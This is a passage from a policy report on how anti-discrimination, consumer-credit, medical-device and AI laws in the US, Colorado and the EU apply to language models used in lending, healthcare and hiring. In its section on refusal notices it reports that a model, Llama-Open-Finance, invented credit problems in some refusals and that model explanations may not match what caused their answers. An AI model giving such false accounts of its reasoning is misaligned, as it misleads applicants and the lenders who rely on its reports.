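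The court may dismiss the case without deciding either point. To sue, an organisation has to show that the rule directly interferes with its core activities, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The alliance says that lenders will stop working with it on disparate impact, but a court dismissed a similar case that it brought against the US housing department in 2018. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule, so it remains in force while the case continues. The two sides were due to file their main arguments between September and December 2026.

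#### Notices that explain a refusal

US lenders generally have 30 days to tell an applicant about a refusal, and must give the specific main reasons or explain how to get them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

Lenders have difficulty giving accurate reasons for a language model's decision. A conventional scoring system can list the items on which an applicant lost the most points, but a language model's explanation may not match what caused its answer. Llama-Open-Finance invented credit problems in some of its refusals, and a lender that repeated them to applicants would be giving false information. It is safer for conventional software to make the decision and supply the reasons, and for the language model only to put those reasons into plain English.

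### Healthcare

Section 1557 forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers any tool, automated or not, that a provider uses to support clinical decisions. Since May 2025, providers have had a continuing duty to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use protected characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

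The rule doesn't ban the use of age, sex or race, which suits medicine better than a blanket ban. But the duty to look for such inputs works best for tools like the old kidney formula, where race is an explicit variable. Patient records nearly always include age and sex, so on a cautious reading, the duties apply to almost any language model that reads those records.

A hospital that searched for protected inputs would also miss a tool like the risk-scoring program that used past spending as a measure of illness. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital would have to find the problem some other way.

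In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's extension of sex discrimination to gender identity. This weakens legal protection for transgender patients, for whom the Mount Sinai study found some of the largest differences in mental-health referrals. The ruling left the rule's duties in place for the other characteristics, but the federal campaign against disparate impact makes vigorous enforcement unlikely. Patients may find it hard to enforce the duties themselves. Section 1557 borrows its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, and the Supreme Court has held that private individuals can't bring disparate impact claims under Title VI.

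#### When the software counts as a medical device

A separate set of rules asks whether software is safe and effective. US law exempts software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
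- It lets the professional review the basis for its advice independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A model that summarises guidelines and shows its sources could qualify, but a tool that reads scans, or one whose maker intends it to give treatment advice directly to patients, could not. Emergency triage is a difficult case because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has taken the view that clinicians can't properly review the basis for advice when a decision is urgent.

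The last condition assumes that a clinician who can see the model's reasons can judge its advice. In the trial by Chanda and colleagues, convincing sources made wrong advice harder to reject, so a model could meet the condition and still mislead its users.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI in 2024. It would have required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, to manage risks and to assess the systems' impact. Businesses called it too complex, and the AI company xAI sued to block it. In May 2026, before the main duties took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

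Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* describes the new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's legal challenge delays it.

| | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Prevent discrimination | Inform people and let them respond |
| Before a decision | Risk management and impact assessments | Notice that the organisation uses an automated tool |
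| After a bad outcome | Explanation, correction and appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable |

The law covers employment, lending and healthcare services, among other areas, and applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision. Under its fairly strict definition of human review, the reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, look at the primary evidence and not simply defer to the tool. But the review happens only if someone gets a bad outcome and asks for it.

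The law exempts much of the use this report describes. Most healthcare organisations are largely exempt, as are FDA-regulated medical devices. The law also doesn't cover tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, so a mistake in a loan summary could change the lending decision without the law requiring any notice.

Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 they must usually give organisations 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. People can still sue under Colorado's discrimination laws. In those cases courts will divide liability between the developer and the user according to fault, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own conduct to the other.

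### The EU AI Act

The EU has kept the AI Act's duties to prevent harm but delayed when they take effect. The Act treats tools for recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage as high-risk. Developers of these tools will have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and design for human oversight. Organisations that use the tools will also have duties, such as telling people when a tool is used in decisions about them.

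These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. For AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, which can include a medical device, the date is 2 August 2028. The delay is meant to allow time for technical standards and guidance. Existing European discrimination and data protection law applies in the meantime.

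The amended act also makes it easier to look for bias. European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, which employers need to compare pass rates between groups. The amendment permits using such data, with safeguards, when strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias, and extends this permission to systems that are not high-risk. It is needed for checks on real decisions but not for audits that swap invented names.

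### Preventing discrimination or disclosing the tool

Some good arguments support Colorado's change of approach. A duty to prevent discrimination is hard to comply with when there is no agreed way to measure discrimination. Banks and colleagues explain that a model usually can't satisfy every measure of fairness at once. If two groups differ in how often they repay, for example, a lender generally can't give them equal approval rates and equal error rates while making each score mean the same thing for both. A duty to reduce disparities may also lead employers to make the kind of race-conscious correction that *Ricci* made risky.

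Disclosure avoids these problems and makes it easier for applicants to challenge a decision. Claims Journal reports that few people have sued over AI hiring tools, possibly because many applicants don't know when employers use them. Someone who receives a notice at least knows what to ask about, and can correct a wrong date or add a missing qualification.

The argument against relying on notices is that they tell people only about their own case, so they can't reveal whether an output would change with a person's identity. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* argues that opaque models make it impossible to detect the use of protected characteristics, so the law has to look at effects. Matched-pair audits can detect it, so "impossible" is too strong, but applicants rarely have the access needed to run one.

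There is therefore a stronger case for requiring organisations to test their tools as well as disclose them. A name-swap test shows only whether otherwise identical people get the same answer, and it doesn't commit anyone to equal outcomes. Supporters of colour-blind rules and supporters of disparate-impact rules should both want to know the result. New York City's experience suggests that a regulator also needs to check whether organisations comply.
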